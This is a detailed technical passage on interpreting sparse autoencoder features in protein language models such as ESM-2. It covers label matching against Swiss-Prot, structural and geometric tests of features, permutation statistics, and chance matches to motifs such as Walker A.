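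Claude's detailed description of feature 9047 shows how sampling across the activation range can help. The strongest activations, above 0.9, came from glycosyltransferases, which attach sugars to other molecules, and particularly from glycogen synthases. Activations between 0.3 and 0.8 came from other transferases and synthetases that bind their substrates in a similar way. Someone who read only the ten strongest examples might well have called 9047 a glycogen synthase feature.

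In that case, the proteins with weaker activations broaden the label. They can also contradict it, as in MetXA, where feature 237 was apparently active near a phenylalanine even though its hundred strongest windows had suggested a tyrosine.

In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) instead labelled ESM-2's neurons by showing a language model only the proteins that activated each neuron most strongly. One label is "proteins with tryptophan synthase activity and negative gravy scores". GRAVY is a protein's average hydrophobicity, and most soluble proteins have a negative value, so the second half of the label rules out very little. This would probably have been obvious if the prompt had also included a few proteins that don't activate the neuron.

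They did test the labels on other proteins. A second model predicted each neuron's activation from the label, the sequence and the protein's annotations, and they kept the candidate label that gave the highest correlation. This removes some bad labels, but the chosen label's correlation is likely to be a little too high because they used it to select the label. The annotations can also reveal the answer, as they can in the test with Claude.

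The best-known warning about top examples comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a language model for ordinary text that learns by filling in hidden words, much as ESM-2 fills in residues. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 of the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

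The annotators read the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons, along with random sets, without knowing which sets were random. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern usually changed from one collection of sentences to another, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They attribute it partly to the collections occupying separate regions of BERT's internal space. They also point out that similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the top ten are often neighbours.

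Their result for random directions is more worrying for the check on protein features. When they replaced the neuron with a random mixture of neurons, the top ten sentences had a pattern 82 per cent of the time, so a clear pattern was no evidence that the model used that direction. Related proteins lie close together in ESM-2's internal space, so a random direction could also put a single family at the top. To test this, one could rank Swiss-Prot proteins along many random directions and count how often the top ten come from one family. If they usually do, finding one family at the top is weak evidence about what a feature detects.

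This experiment compared collections rather than strong and weak activations, and it used neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features. The evidence from protein models is less direct. Setlur and colleagues sample across activation levels when they test database labels, but they use top-activating proteins for motifs and geometry, so those results don't show whether the same motif explains the weaker activations. Someone could use the public ESMC activations that Hu and colleagues describe to compare both activation levels and collections, such as Swiss-Prot and proteins from unstudied microbes.

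### Swiss-Prot labels and two controls

Simon and Zou also matched features to Swiss-Prot labels without Claude. For each feature and label, they tried five thresholds for counting the feature as "on" (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and kept the one with the highest F1. With 10,240 features and 433 labels, there are about 22 million combinations of feature, label and threshold per layer, so some will match by chance. To guard against this, they searched for matches in 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also exceeded an F1 of 0.5 in another 25,000. But they split the proteins randomly, so a match could still hold up because related proteins were in both sets.

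Both Nudix labels matched at least one feature but no neuron. Since the network with shuffled weights gave no biological matches, these matches depend on something ESM-2 learned.

The same control would be useful for Claude's descriptions. If descriptions of features from the shuffled network also predicted activations with a correlation of about 0.7, the median of 0.72 would be much less impressive.

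A feature that closely matches a Swiss-Prot label does not always have a description that predicts its activation equally well. Feature 1503 matches the label for the barrel of TonB-dependent transporters almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998, but Claude's description of it scores only 0.73 at predicting activation. Across the tested features, the correlation between the two measures was just 0.11. Simon and Zou take this as a sign that Claude can describe features that the labels miss. The low correlation may also arise because F1 treats activation as a yes or no, while the prediction test measures how well a description predicts the strength of activation in each protein, which no Swiss-Prot label records.

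All these numbers come from the smallest ESM-2 model. In a revised preprint, Simon and Zou report that the 650-million-parameter model has substantially more features that match known concepts.

### When the label is missing

B2GFH1 was the only protein that strongly activated the feature but had no Nudix box label. The sequence around the residue where the feature activated closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes, and the protein's InterPro entry lists a Nudix motif. Simon and Zou conclude that the Swiss-Prot label was missing. They found a similar case with feature 436, which activates on a stretch of about 80 residues in the peptidase S1 family of protein-cutting enzymes. They also used feature 9047 to propose binding sites for a sugar nucleotide and magnesium in bacterial glycosyltransferases, which they note still need validation.

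InterPro already listed the Nudix motif, so the missing label was a gap in Swiss-Prot, not in biologists' knowledge. Reviewers on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, asked whether a BLAST search would also have found the label, and whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had it. They also asked whether the proteins that activate the glycosyltransferase feature are close relatives. If they are, one could copy the binding site annotations between them without a language model.

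The preprint states that such mismatches often indicate missing annotations, but three examples can't establish how often. Suppose $N_+$ proteins have the motif, curators failed to label a fraction $m$ of them, and the feature activates on a fraction $R$ of those. Suppose it also activates by mistake on a fraction $e$ of the $N_-$ proteins without the motif. The share of mismatches that are real missing labels is then

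$$\frac{R\,m\,N_+}{R\,m\,N_+ + e\,N_-}$$

In a hypothetical set of 50,000 proteins, 100 have a motif, and curators missed two of them. A feature that detects both, but also activates by mistake on one in 10,000 of the other proteins, will make about five errors, so only two of its seven mismatches with the annotations will be discoveries. If the curators had missed 20, the same feature would produce 20 discoveries and five errors. Mismatches are therefore more likely to be discoveries for properties that curators seldom record, such as exact binding sites, although these properties are also the hardest to confirm.

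In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated the search and reported at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies domains by their shape. Someone could estimate how many of these are errors by comparing the structures by hand for a random sample.

The sequence is often enough to tell whether an activation marks a real Nudix box. If all nine restricted positions around the residue where the feature activates fit the pattern, the match is almost certainly not due to chance. If the fold is right but the metal-binding glutamates are missing, the protein is probably a relative that has lost the activity, as the pseudokinase HER3 has among kinases, and adding the label would put an error into the database. If nothing nearby resembles the box, the activation is either a false positive or a response to something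 the feature's description leaves out. Knowing the feature's usual activation level on Nudix hydrolases would help here, since a weak activation is easier to dismiss than one near the maximum.

Using proteins whose records lack the motif label, such as B2GFH1, would also make the description test fairer. Claude would have to recognise the Nudix box from the sequence, unless a protein's name or family revealed it.

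## Features that follow structure when sequences do not match

The Nudix box restricts nine positions, so anyone can check a suspected match by reading the sequence. But 14 layer 4 features have no motif in their sequence logos. Some of these may respond to stretches with the same folded shape, since many different sequences can form a shape such as two strands joined by a tight turn.

To find out whether a feature follows structure, one has to compare the structures of its top-activating proteins. Tsui and colleagues did this by eye when they gave an ESM-2 feature a Rossmann-fold label, but there are also ways to measure structural similarity.

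### Laying one piece over another

Silberg and colleagues' method, feature-guided local structural alignment, takes the structural neighbourhood of about 100 residues around the activation peak in each of a feature's top proteins. It then superimposes these pieces and measures how far apart matching residues are. The activation determines where to look, so the method doesn't need to search whole proteins for a piece that fits.

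The measure is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the positions of the $i$-th pair of matching atoms, usually the alpha carbons (one per residue), then

$$\text{RMSD} = \min_{R,\,t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert R\,u_i + t - v_i\rVert^2}$$

The rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ move the first piece to where it best fits the second. The RMSD is in ångströms (Å), and neighbouring alpha carbons in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) compared experimental structures of 17 proteins with predictions from ESMFold, a program that folds proteins using ESM-2's internal states. The average RMSD was 3.1 Å. It rose to 15.1 Å when the information from ESM-2 was removed, and the predictions then bore little resemblance to the real structures.

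Because RMSD squares the distances, a small part of the piece can dominate it. Suppose 90 of 100 residues are 1 Å out of place and a flexible loop of ten residues is 10 Å out of place. The RMSD is about 3.3 Å, the same as if every residue were 3.3 Å out of place. A feature that peaks in the well-fitting part could therefore fail a strict threshold because of an unrelated loop.

A 100-residue piece may also be longer than the patterns many features detect. If a feature responds to one kind of turn wherever it occurs, its top proteins may have different folds around the turn, in which case the pieces won't superimpose. The method is better suited to features that respond to a domain or a large part of one.

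Homology could again explain a good fit. Haemoglobin and myoglobin have quite different sequences, but their chains superimpose to within about 2 Å. A feature that only detected the globin family would therefore pass the structural test, even if the sequence alignment looked like noise. Comparing the fit at the peak with the fit at another matching position in the same proteins would show whether this is happening.

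Silberg and colleagues tested the features on unannotated metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA in environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Of 10,240 features, 615 (6 per cent) were consistently active on similar structures in these proteins. The researchers used these 615 features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to proteins already characterised. This makes close homology a less likely explanation, though distant homology could still account for many of the matches. The figure of 615 is also not an estimate of how many features follow structure, because a feature that never activates on the metagenomic proteins could not pass the test.

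### Predicting where a feature fires from the backbone

Setlur and colleagues tested whether the shape of a protein's chain predicts which of its residues activate a feature, as it should if the feature follows shape.

They trained sparse autoencoders on layers 2, 4 and 6 of the smallest ESM-2 model and ran them on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins clustered at 30 per cent identity. For each feature, they took up to 500 of the top-activating proteins and fetched their predicted structures from AlphaFold's public database. They reduced each structure to its alpha carbons and described every residue by the 21-residue window centred on it.

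The description consists of 44 numbers. Many of them measure how the chain bends and twists. If $c_i$ is the position of the $i$-th alpha carbon, the direction of the chain and its curvature there are

$$T_i = \frac{c_{i+1} - c_{i-1}}{\lVert c_{i+1} - c_{i-1}\rVert}, \qquad \kappa_i = \lVert T_{i-1} \times T_i \rVert$$

The curvature is the sine of the angle between successive directions, so it is 0 where the chain runs straight and 1 where it turns at a right angle. Other numbers measure the flatness of the window, the distance between its ends, and how many residues from elsewhere in the protein lie within 8 or 12 Å. Five numbers describe the amino acids in the window.

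For each feature, Setlur and colleagues counted a residue as active if the feature's activation there was in the top fifth of its non-zero values. They then trained a classifier to distinguish active residues from others, including residues where the activation was zero and harder cases where it was weak. The classifier consisted of 80 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

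For comparison, they used their MEME motif scores, built from 15-residue windows around the peaks, with three windows from each of up to 60 proteins per feature. (The main text describes these proteins as top-activating, but the appendix says they are the 20 strongest plus up to ten from each of four activation levels.) They chose shorter windows for MEME because sequence motifs longer than 15 residues are rare. They also tested whether the active residues could be predicted from InterPro labels, or from simple positions in the chain such as the first 20 residues or the middle third.

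### What a hundred shuffles can show

Every method gives some score even on a feature that it has nothing to do with. To find out what score to expect by luck, Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active labels within each protein, which keeps the number of active residues but moves them to random places. They did this 100 times for each feature and method. In the usual formula, if $b$ of the 100 shuffles score at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

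$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + 100}$$

With 10,240 features, a cutoff of $p < 0.05$ would let through about 500 by luck alone. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. One sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. Here $m$ is 10,240 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The results were:

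| Method | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Position in the chain | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Sequence motif (MEME) | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| InterPro label, residue by residue | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |

In layer 4, geometry predicted the active residues of about 9,500 features better than chance. The procedure allows for about 475 false positives among them.

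A hundred shuffles are rather few for this many features. The lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and by the inequality above no feature can pass at that value unless at least 2,028 do. With 92.8 per cent of features passing, the cutoff is 0.046, so a feature counts as significant even if three of its 100 shuffles did as well as the real data. Setlur and colleagues suggest higher-resolution permutation tests for future work.

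Shuffling also makes the test easier to pass than it appears. Active residues often sit side by side, and neighbouring residues have nearly the same geometry because their windows share 20 of 21 residues. A stretch of ten active residues is therefore closer to one observation than to ten, but shuffling scatters them as if they were independent. A stricter test would shift the whole activation pattern along the chain, keeping each stretch intact.

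The main test could also be biased towards the real labels, because the classifier was trained on them and stays fixed while the labels are shuffled. Retraining the classifier for every shuffle in layer 4 reduced the number of significant features by only about 0.3 per cent.

A feature can reach significance here with only a small preference for a property, as the row for position in the chain shows best. Almost four-fifths of the layer 4 features passed with only a rule such as "in the last tenth of the protein", though it is implausible that so many of ESM-2's features detect a place in the chain. Many kinds of residue are a little more common in some parts of a protein than in others, which is enough for a position rule to do better than the shuffles.

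### Most of the scores are low

Setlur and colleagues warn that significance measures a departure from the shuffled data, not how well an annotation predicts. They scored the geometric predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve on 10,000 proteins that they had kept out of training. Among the significant features, the scores fell as follows:

| Area under the curve | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
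|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 95.2% | 81.7% | 91.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.3% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| above 0.6 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

About 1,740 features, or 17 per cent of all those in layer 4, score above 0.3, the paper's threshold for taking a geometric annotation seriously. About 575, or 6 per cent, score above 0.6. Both percentages are much lower than 92.8 per cent.

A score of 0.3 is still informative. Suppose a feature is active on four residues of a 400-residue protein, and the classifier ranks those four 2nd, 5th, 10th and 20th out of 400. The precision at those ranks is 1/2, 2/5, 3/10 and 4/20, and the average, which is close to the area under the curve, is 0.35. The top 20 residues include all four active ones, but also 16 inactive ones. A biologist could use a description of that quality to decide where to look, but not to determine what the feature detects there.

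The geometric classifier does well on some individual features, scoring 0.62 on Swiss-Prot for feature 8518. In the protein P37016, this feature is active between residues 125 and 175, a region rich in strongly twisted, closely packed strands. It also activates on six metagenomic families, where the classifier scores 0.73 on average without further training. The example Setlur and colleagues show from these families again has two strand-rich regions joined by a turn.

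Few features transfer this well. Of the 10,240 features in layer 4, 376 (3.7 per cent) had a median score above 0.5 on the metagenomic proteins that activated them. This is of the same order as the 6 per cent that Silberg and colleagues found with superposition. The two groups used different criteria, so the percentages need not agree, but in both studies a structural label seems to remain accurate on unfamiliar proteins for only a small minority of features.

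### Is geometry really ahead of sequence?

Part of the gap between 92.8 per cent for geometry and 77.6 per cent for motifs probably reflects a better learner, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that many features follow shape rather than sequence. The geometric classifier learns from up to 500 proteins, including residues where the feature is silent, and can combine 44 numbers in complicated ways. MEME learns from at most 180 short windows around strong activations, and each feature's score comes from a single best motif. Training the same kind of classifier on the letters of the 21-residue window would show how much of geometry's lead remains.

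Even a fair comparison would not separate the effects of structure and sequence, because sequence largely determines structure. For example, the kinase feature L3/1918 might respond only to the amino acids in the HRD motif. A classifier given only the backbone could still score highly on this feature, because the catalytic loop has nearly the same backbone in every active kinase, and the classifier could learn to find the HRD residues from the loop's bends and contacts. Clustering at 30 per cent identity doesn't prevent this, because kinases below that threshold still share the loop.

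The problem is more direct with the five inputs that describe amino acids, which are the fractions of the window that are glycine or proline, hydrophobic, charged, polar, and aromatic. If a feature fired on every proline, the glycine and proline fraction would help to predict it, and the result would appear in the table as geometry. Setlur and colleagues included these inputs as weak chemical hints, and they report that for layer 4 features with scores above 0.3, the classifiers relied overwhelmingly on the geometric inputs.

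That makes it unlikely that composition produced most of the better scores, but it doesn't rule out an effect of amino acid identity. Prolines kink the chain and glycines are common in tight turns, so a classifier may recognise them from the bend without using composition. Leaving out the five inputs would not prevent this. A better control is to measure how well the amino acid at each residue predicts the activation by itself, and count only what geometry adds. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to ESMFold's folding component, includes a control for residue identity. Another option is to repeat the analysis on an ESM-2 with shuffled weights. If many of that network's single-residue features also passed the geometric test, the 92.8 per cent would mean very little.

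Random directions in the intact model would also be worth testing. *Inferring Local Protein Structural Similarity from Sequence Alone* reports that locally similar structures can be found by averaging a protein language model's internal states over sliding windows and comparing the averages. The state as a whole therefore contains information about local shape, so an arbitrary direction may correlate with local shape as strongly as a feature does.

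### Predicted structures

The AlphaFold structures could also share errors with ESM-2. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape largely from residues that changed together as its relatives evolved, and ESM-2 learns the same sort of pattern from its training sequences. If a misleading pattern caused AlphaFold to misplace a strand, an ESM-2 feature that followed the same pattern would agree with the wrong structure. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity.

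For most Swiss-Prot proteins the risk is small, because AlphaFold's predictions for them have high confidence scores, with a median of 91 out of 100. Setlur and colleagues also repeated the analysis with crystal structures for seven proteins. The scores hardly changed, and the largest difference was a drop from 0.725 to 0.694.

The check provides limited evidence because the predicted and experimental structures are within 0.5 Å of each other for five of the seven proteins, so their scores should be almost identical. Q46901 is the most informative case because its two structures differ by 4.96 Å. Its score changed only from 0.302 to 0.283, which is reassuring, although it was already low. A difference of that size can also come from two rigid parts of a protein meeting at a different angle, which would leave most 21-residue windows unchanged. The metagenomic results call for more caution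 because AlphaFold's predictions for those proteins are less certain.

ESM-2 receives only a sequence, so its features can "read structure" only in the sense that they respond to whatever in the sequence goes with a shape. A model that also accepts structures allows a more direct test, in which one adds the structure and keeps the sequence the same. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* studies such a model, ESM-3, which takes in structures as a string of tokens. The 15.2 per cent of ESM-3 features that respond most to these tokens correlate more strongly with ESM-2 features (0.54) than the features that ignore the tokens do (0.45). This modest difference is some evidence that ESM-2 learns, from sequence alone, features that ESM-3 uses for shape.

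### Four features in one domain

Geometry is most useful when a database label is correct but too coarse. Setlur and colleagues found four layer 4 features whose active residues all match the same InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". This is the HATPase domain that dominated Nainani and colleagues' results for topoisomerase 2. A test that scores whole proteins can't tell these four features apart, just as it can't with Simon and Zou's three kinase features.

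On the human enzyme Q15120 they are active in different places:

| Feature | Where it is active |
|---|---|
| 6775 | first and last thirds of a helix-rich region at one end |
| 5508 | middle third of the same region |
| 9608 | the stretches connecting two helix-rich regions |
| 8254 | the next helix-rich region along |

The geometric classifier predicts each of these features with a score above 0.65. Across the proteins that the features share, 80.6 per cent of comparisons show no overlap between the active residues.

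To count such cases automatically, Setlur and colleagues listed how much each feature's classifier relied on each of the 44 inputs. They called two features distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their lists was below 0.5. In layer 4, where the comparison covered 578 InterPro labels, 77.5 per cent of the features with a shared label were distinguishable. The figure was 59.2 per cent in layer 2 and 68.9 per cent in layer 6.

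The cosine is a crude measure of whether two features differ. Suppose one classifier relies 80 per cent on curvature and 20 per cent on torsion, the twist of the chain, and another has the proportions reversed. Their cosine is 0.47, so the features count as different. But bends and twists usually occur together, so a classifier retrained for the same feature on other proteins might shift its reliance from one to the other. The cosine can also miss real differences. The classifiers for a feature that detects sharp bends and one that detects straight chains might both rely entirely on curvature, and their cosine would be 1. To see how much of the 77.5 per cent is noise, one could train two classifiers for each feature on separate halves of its proteins and count how often they are "distinguishable". The lack of overlap on real proteins is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

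Silberg and colleagues had earlier looked for finer labels by hand, using a language model to help search the literature. They found more specific subdomains for six of eight features. The manual search is slow, but it gives biologists a name to work with rather than the list of bends and distances that the geometric method produces.

### Removing a feature and watching the contacts

If a feature represents shape, removing it should change the shape the model predicts. The smallest ESM-2 doesn't output a structure, so Setlur and colleagues used its predicted contacts, which are the probabilities that each pair of residues lies close together. They reduced a feature's activation in layer 4, decoded the altered features back into the model's internal state, and ran the remaining layers.

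They began with feature 373. The best predictor of where it fires is the average distance along the chain between a residue and the others within 12 Å of it in space. In the 20 proteins that activate the feature most strongly, they weakened it in 11 steps, from no change to complete removal, and calculated this average from the predicted contacts at each step. The average shifted steadily as the feature weakened. The effect was concentrated at intermediate distances along the chain, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, removing the feature made contacts between residues 13 to 48 places apart less likely, while a figure caption describes a rise in probability at 25 to 48.

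A steady response is weak evidence that a feature represents shape, since small changes to a network's internal state often have roughly proportional effects whatever they represent. Removing almost any feature that helps predict contacts could also change their average distance by disturbing the long-range ones, which are the hardest to predict. Setlur and colleagues dealt with this better in the larger experiment, where they removed 200 features one at a time across 947 proteins and compared each with control features that were active about as often but were best predicted by a different geometric quantity. For a significant proportion of the 200, removing the feature shifted the contacts in its own geometric quantity more than removing the controls did.

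This is good evidence that some of the geometric features affect predicted contacts in a specific way. Setlur and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, though, and a contact map leaves out most of what the 44 inputs describe, such as the twist of the chain. ESMFold would allow a fuller test, because Parsan, Yang and Yang found that it predicts structures almost as accurately from the autoencoder's reconstruction (an RMSD of 3.2 Å) as from the original internal states. One could remove a single feature from the reconstruction, predict the structure again, and measure the RMSD between the two predictions, first in the 21 residues around the feature's peak and then in windows where the feature was inactive.

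## The Walker A motif and other patterns shared by unrelated proteins

Unrelated proteins can share a stretch of sequence as well as a shape. The best-known example is the Walker A motif, or P-loop, eight residues that many proteins use to bind ATP or GTP. If a feature's top proteins come from several families and all have this motif at the peak, "Walker A detector" is an obvious label and has better support than the HRD label did. But the same eight residues also occur in proteins that don't bind ATP or GTP, so the alignment can support the label without showing what the motif does in the query protein.

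### One pattern, several folds

PROSITE is a long-running catalogue of protein patterns. PROSITE's *ATP/GTP-binding site motif A (P-loop)* gives the motif as [AG]-x(4)-G-K-[ST], where brackets list the amino acids allowed at a position and x(4) stands for any four residues. Five of these six sequences fit it:

```
human H-Ras                  G A G G V G K S
E. coli RecA                 G P E S S G K T
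E. coli PEP carboxykinase    G L S G T G K T
human chymotrypsin B         A T T G W G K T
human ferritin light chain   A E D E W G K T
E. coli adenylate kinase     G A P G A G K G
```

H-Ras, which passes on growth signals, and RecA, which helps repair DNA, both hold a phosphate with a flexible loop between a strand and a helix. They have the same core fold, so they probably inherited the loop from a common ancestor. PEP carboxykinase, an enzyme that helps make glucose, also uses such a loop to bind ATP but has a different fold, so its loop may have evolved separately.

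PROSITE lists chymotrypsin, which digests proteins, and ferritin, which stores iron, as proteins that fit the Walker A pattern but definitely do not bind ATP or GTP. The pattern also misses some proteins that do bind ATP. Adenylate kinase has a working P-loop whose last residue doesn't fit the pattern, protein kinases have a slightly different loop, and a group of ion pumps has a completely different ATP site.

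If the first five proteins were a feature's five top-activating sequences, their alignment would look excellent, because the glycine and lysine near the end never vary while the four positions before them vary freely. This would be good evidence that the feature responds to those residues, but not that it responds to ATP or GTP binding, since two of the five proteins bind neither.

### How many matches come from chance

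The pattern is eight residues long but restricts only four of them, two rather loosely. In Swiss-Prot, about 8.3 per cent of residues are alanine, 7.1 per cent glycine, 5.8 per cent lysine, 6.7 per cent serine and 5.4 per cent threonine. If residues were independent, the probability that the pattern begins at a given position would be

$$p = (f_A + f_G)\,f_G\,f_K\,(f_S + f_T) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

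That is about one position in 13,000, so the pattern is slightly more common than the three-residue H-R-D.

Swiss-Prot contains 576,073 sequences and 209,202,719 residues, with an average sequence length of 363 residues (UniProt, 2026). The pattern could begin at 356 positions in a protein of that length, and about 2.6 per cent of such proteins should contain it by chance. The whole database should contain roughly 15,000 chance matches. PROSITE's *entry PS00017* (1990) has a skip flag, so scanning programs leave out this pattern by default.

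Genuine sites are more common. P-loop proteins make up about a tenth of the proteins in many genomes. If the same share of Swiss-Prot proteins had a genuine site that fits the pattern, that would be about 58,000 proteins, and about one matching protein in five would match only by chance. This is a rough estimate, partly because chance matches are not independent. If the residues arise by chance in an ancestor, its descendants can inherit them, so a single accident can produce matches across a whole family.

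The position of the match also matters. If a feature's top ten proteins are unrelated and of average length, these numbers give about a 24 per cent chance that at least one contains the Walker A pattern somewhere, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one has it at a particular distance from the activation peak. Three matches at the same distance from the peak would therefore be very unlikely unless the feature responds to the motif or to something that usually accompanies it.

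### Why a match does not give the query's function

Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of proteins like the query have a genuine P-loop that fits the pattern, and a fraction $c$ of the others match by chance. The probability that a match in the query is genuine is then

$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + c\,(1-\pi)}$$

With $c$ at 2.6 per cent and $\pi$ at 10 per cent, the probability is 81 per cent. If only one protein in a hundred in the query's group has a P-loop, the probability falls to 28 per cent. For a digestive protease, it would be close to zero.

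Crystal structures suggest a higher share of false matches than the Swiss-Prot estimate. Ramakrishnan, Dani and Ramasarma (2002), in *A conformational analysis of walker motif A*, found that about half of the structures with the sequence did not bind or use nucleotides. Their pattern was stricter, allowing only glycine in the first position, so it should have produced fewer chance matches. The higher share may reflect which proteins crystallographers had studied by then.

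Looking up the matching proteins in a database may not help much, because the annotation can come from the pattern itself. PROSITE's *ProRule PRU00499* (2005), a rule for transferring annotation, uses the Walker A pattern as its predictor and adds the term "ATP binding" and a binding site to each match. Curators can reject a match, but if all the top proteins are annotated "ATP binding", the annotation may only reflect that they contain the motif. Many Swiss-Prot proteins have no experiments of their own, and for 66.9 per cent of entries UniProt infers even the protein's existence from related proteins.

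The structure around the match would be better evidence. In a typical P-loop, the residues form a loop between a strand and a helix, and an aspartate elsewhere in the domain normally helps position a magnesium ion. Even then, the motif only suggests that the protein binds a nucleotide, not what the protein does with it. Kinesins, for example, use ATP to move along filaments, while RecA uses it to repair DNA.

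### The same solution, reached more than once

Evolution sometimes produces the same arrangement twice, which biologists call convergence. Chymotrypsin and subtilisin, a bacterial enzyme used in detergents, both cut proteins with a serine, a histidine and an aspartate. These residues have nearly the same arrangement in space, but the two enzymes have unrelated folds, and the residues occur in a different order along the chain:

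```
chymotrypsin    His 57    Asp 102    Ser 195
subtilisin      Asp 32    His 64     Ser 221
```

To pair all three residues, one has to superimpose them alone. Peak-centred and gapped alignments can't pair all three because both keep each chain's residues in order, and superimposing the backbones doesn't work either.

If a feature were active on the catalytic serine of both enzymes, a peak-centred alignment would show a glycine two places before it (GDSGG in chymotrypsin, GTSMA in subtilisin). The pattern G-x-S occurs by chance more than once in an average protein, so the shared glycine would be very weak evidence that the feature detects the catalytic triad. A better test would be to change the triad's histidine or aspartate in the input and see whether the activation at the serine falls.

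Convergence is more common among short linear motifs, which are a few residues long and usually lie in flexible regions where another protein can bind them. A couple of mutations can create one. Many motifs that bind SH3 domains, a common kind of signalling domain, contain P-x-x-P, two prolines with any two residues between them. At the amino acid frequencies in Swiss-Prot, this pattern begins at about one position in 450, and more than half of average-length proteins should contain it by chance.

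Short linear motifs suit the alignment check because proteins that acquired a motif separately have little else in common. But these motifs also occur often by chance, so finding P-x-x-P at a feature's peak doesn't show that anything binds there. The feature may respond equally to copies with no function.

### Features with a mixed set of top proteins

If half of a feature's top proteins have one fold and half have another, the feature may detect a motif that both groups contain, or it may respond to something different in each group. It may also respond to low-complexity sequence, which consists of only a few kinds of amino acid, often repeated, and occurs in many unrelated proteins.

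Feature 3147 of the smallest ESM-2 model could fit any of these. In Simon and Zou's tests, Claude described it as activating on conserved leucines and cysteines in leucine-rich repeats and metal-binding motifs. Predictions from this description had a correlation of 0.70 with the true activations, the lowest in their table of examples. Predicting full activation for every protein with any activation would do about as well (0.71), so the score gives little support to either half of the description.

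Leucine-rich repeats are units of about 20 to 30 residues that stack into a curved coil. Each unit has leucines at regular intervals and often a cysteine that helps hold the coil together. In many metal-binding motifs, cysteines hold a zinc ion. Leucine-rich repeat proteins and metal-binding proteins could therefore share amino acids where the feature's activation peaks, even though those residues have different roles. If both groups have a leucine at the same distance from the cysteine, one pattern may explain all the top-activating sequences. If the metal-binding proteins have only a pair of cysteines, the feature probably responds to two patterns, or just to cysteine.

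A feature can detect a single pattern even when its top-activating proteins vary widely. Simon and Zou's feature 8386 activates on a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from a six-residue repeat, which occurs in proteins with different functions. Swiss-Prot has no label for it. Simon and Zou suggest that the variety of proteins may explain why Claude's description of this feature predicted activation less well than its descriptions of the more specific motifs shown beside it.

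A search by labels could also miss a genuine Walker A feature. The Swiss-Prot labels that Simon and Zou matched to features include kinesin motor domains, ABC transporters, helicases and several GTP-binding domains, all of which contain a P-loop. Suppose a feature fired on the P-loop in five such families of equal size. For any one family's label, its recall would be 1 but its precision only 0.2, so its F1 would be 0.33, below the 0.5 threshold for a match.

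### Glycines in collagen and in GTP-binding loops

Claude's description of feature 4616 also groups collagen, which has glycine at every third residue, with unrelated GTP-binding motifs. The GTP-binding motif is presumably the P-loop, which is rich in glycine.

Glycine spacing may explain the response to both H-Ras and collagen. The H-Ras loop GAGGVGKS has glycines in positions 1, 3, 4 and 6, which include two pairs three residues apart, the same spacing as in collagen. Arf1, another GTP-binding protein, has the loop GLDAAGKT, with no such pair. If feature 4616 detects the spacing, its activation should be much lower on Arf1's loop than on that of H-Ras, whereas if it detects GTP binding, its activation should be similar on both loops.

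Simon and Zou's steering experiments support the three-residue spacing. Feature 4616 is one of the three periodic glycine features described earlier, and raising it alone at one glycine increased the predicted probability of glycine three places later. When they raised all three features at one glycine in a longer sequence with several hidden positions, the effect weakened with distance and was mostly gone by about the fifth. None of these results has an obvious connection to GTP. However, the experiments do not show what activates the feature in H-Ras, because Simon and Zou changed the feature rather than the input.

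The feature might also respond to glycine-rich sequence in general. Shuffling the residues of a collagen stretch would test this, since it keeps the composition but destroys the regular spacing. Composition clearly dominates some features in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, which reports that for about 400 features, one amino acid accounts for more than 99 per cent of the activated residues. Some of the features with the sharpest sequence patterns, such as f13432 and f28775, respond to repeats of a single amino acid.

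### Comparing features with known motifs

Researchers can test features against a catalogue of experimentally verified motifs, without starting from the features' top proteins. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model*, the first version of the same preprint, Hou, Liu and Shen used the Eukaryotic Linear Motif (ELM) database, which covers targeting signals and sites for binding, docking, modification, degradation and cutting.

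Their autoencoder, MotifAE, has an extra training loss that encourages nearby residues to have similar activations. If $f_i$ is the full list of feature activations at residue $i$ of a protein with $n$ residues, the loss is

$$D_i = \big(\lVert f_{i+1}-f_i\rVert_1,\ \lVert f_{i+2}-f_i\rVert_1,\ \lVert f_{i+3}-f_i\rVert_1\big)$$

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{n-3}\sum_{i=1}^{n-3} \text{softmin}(D_i)\cdot D_i$$

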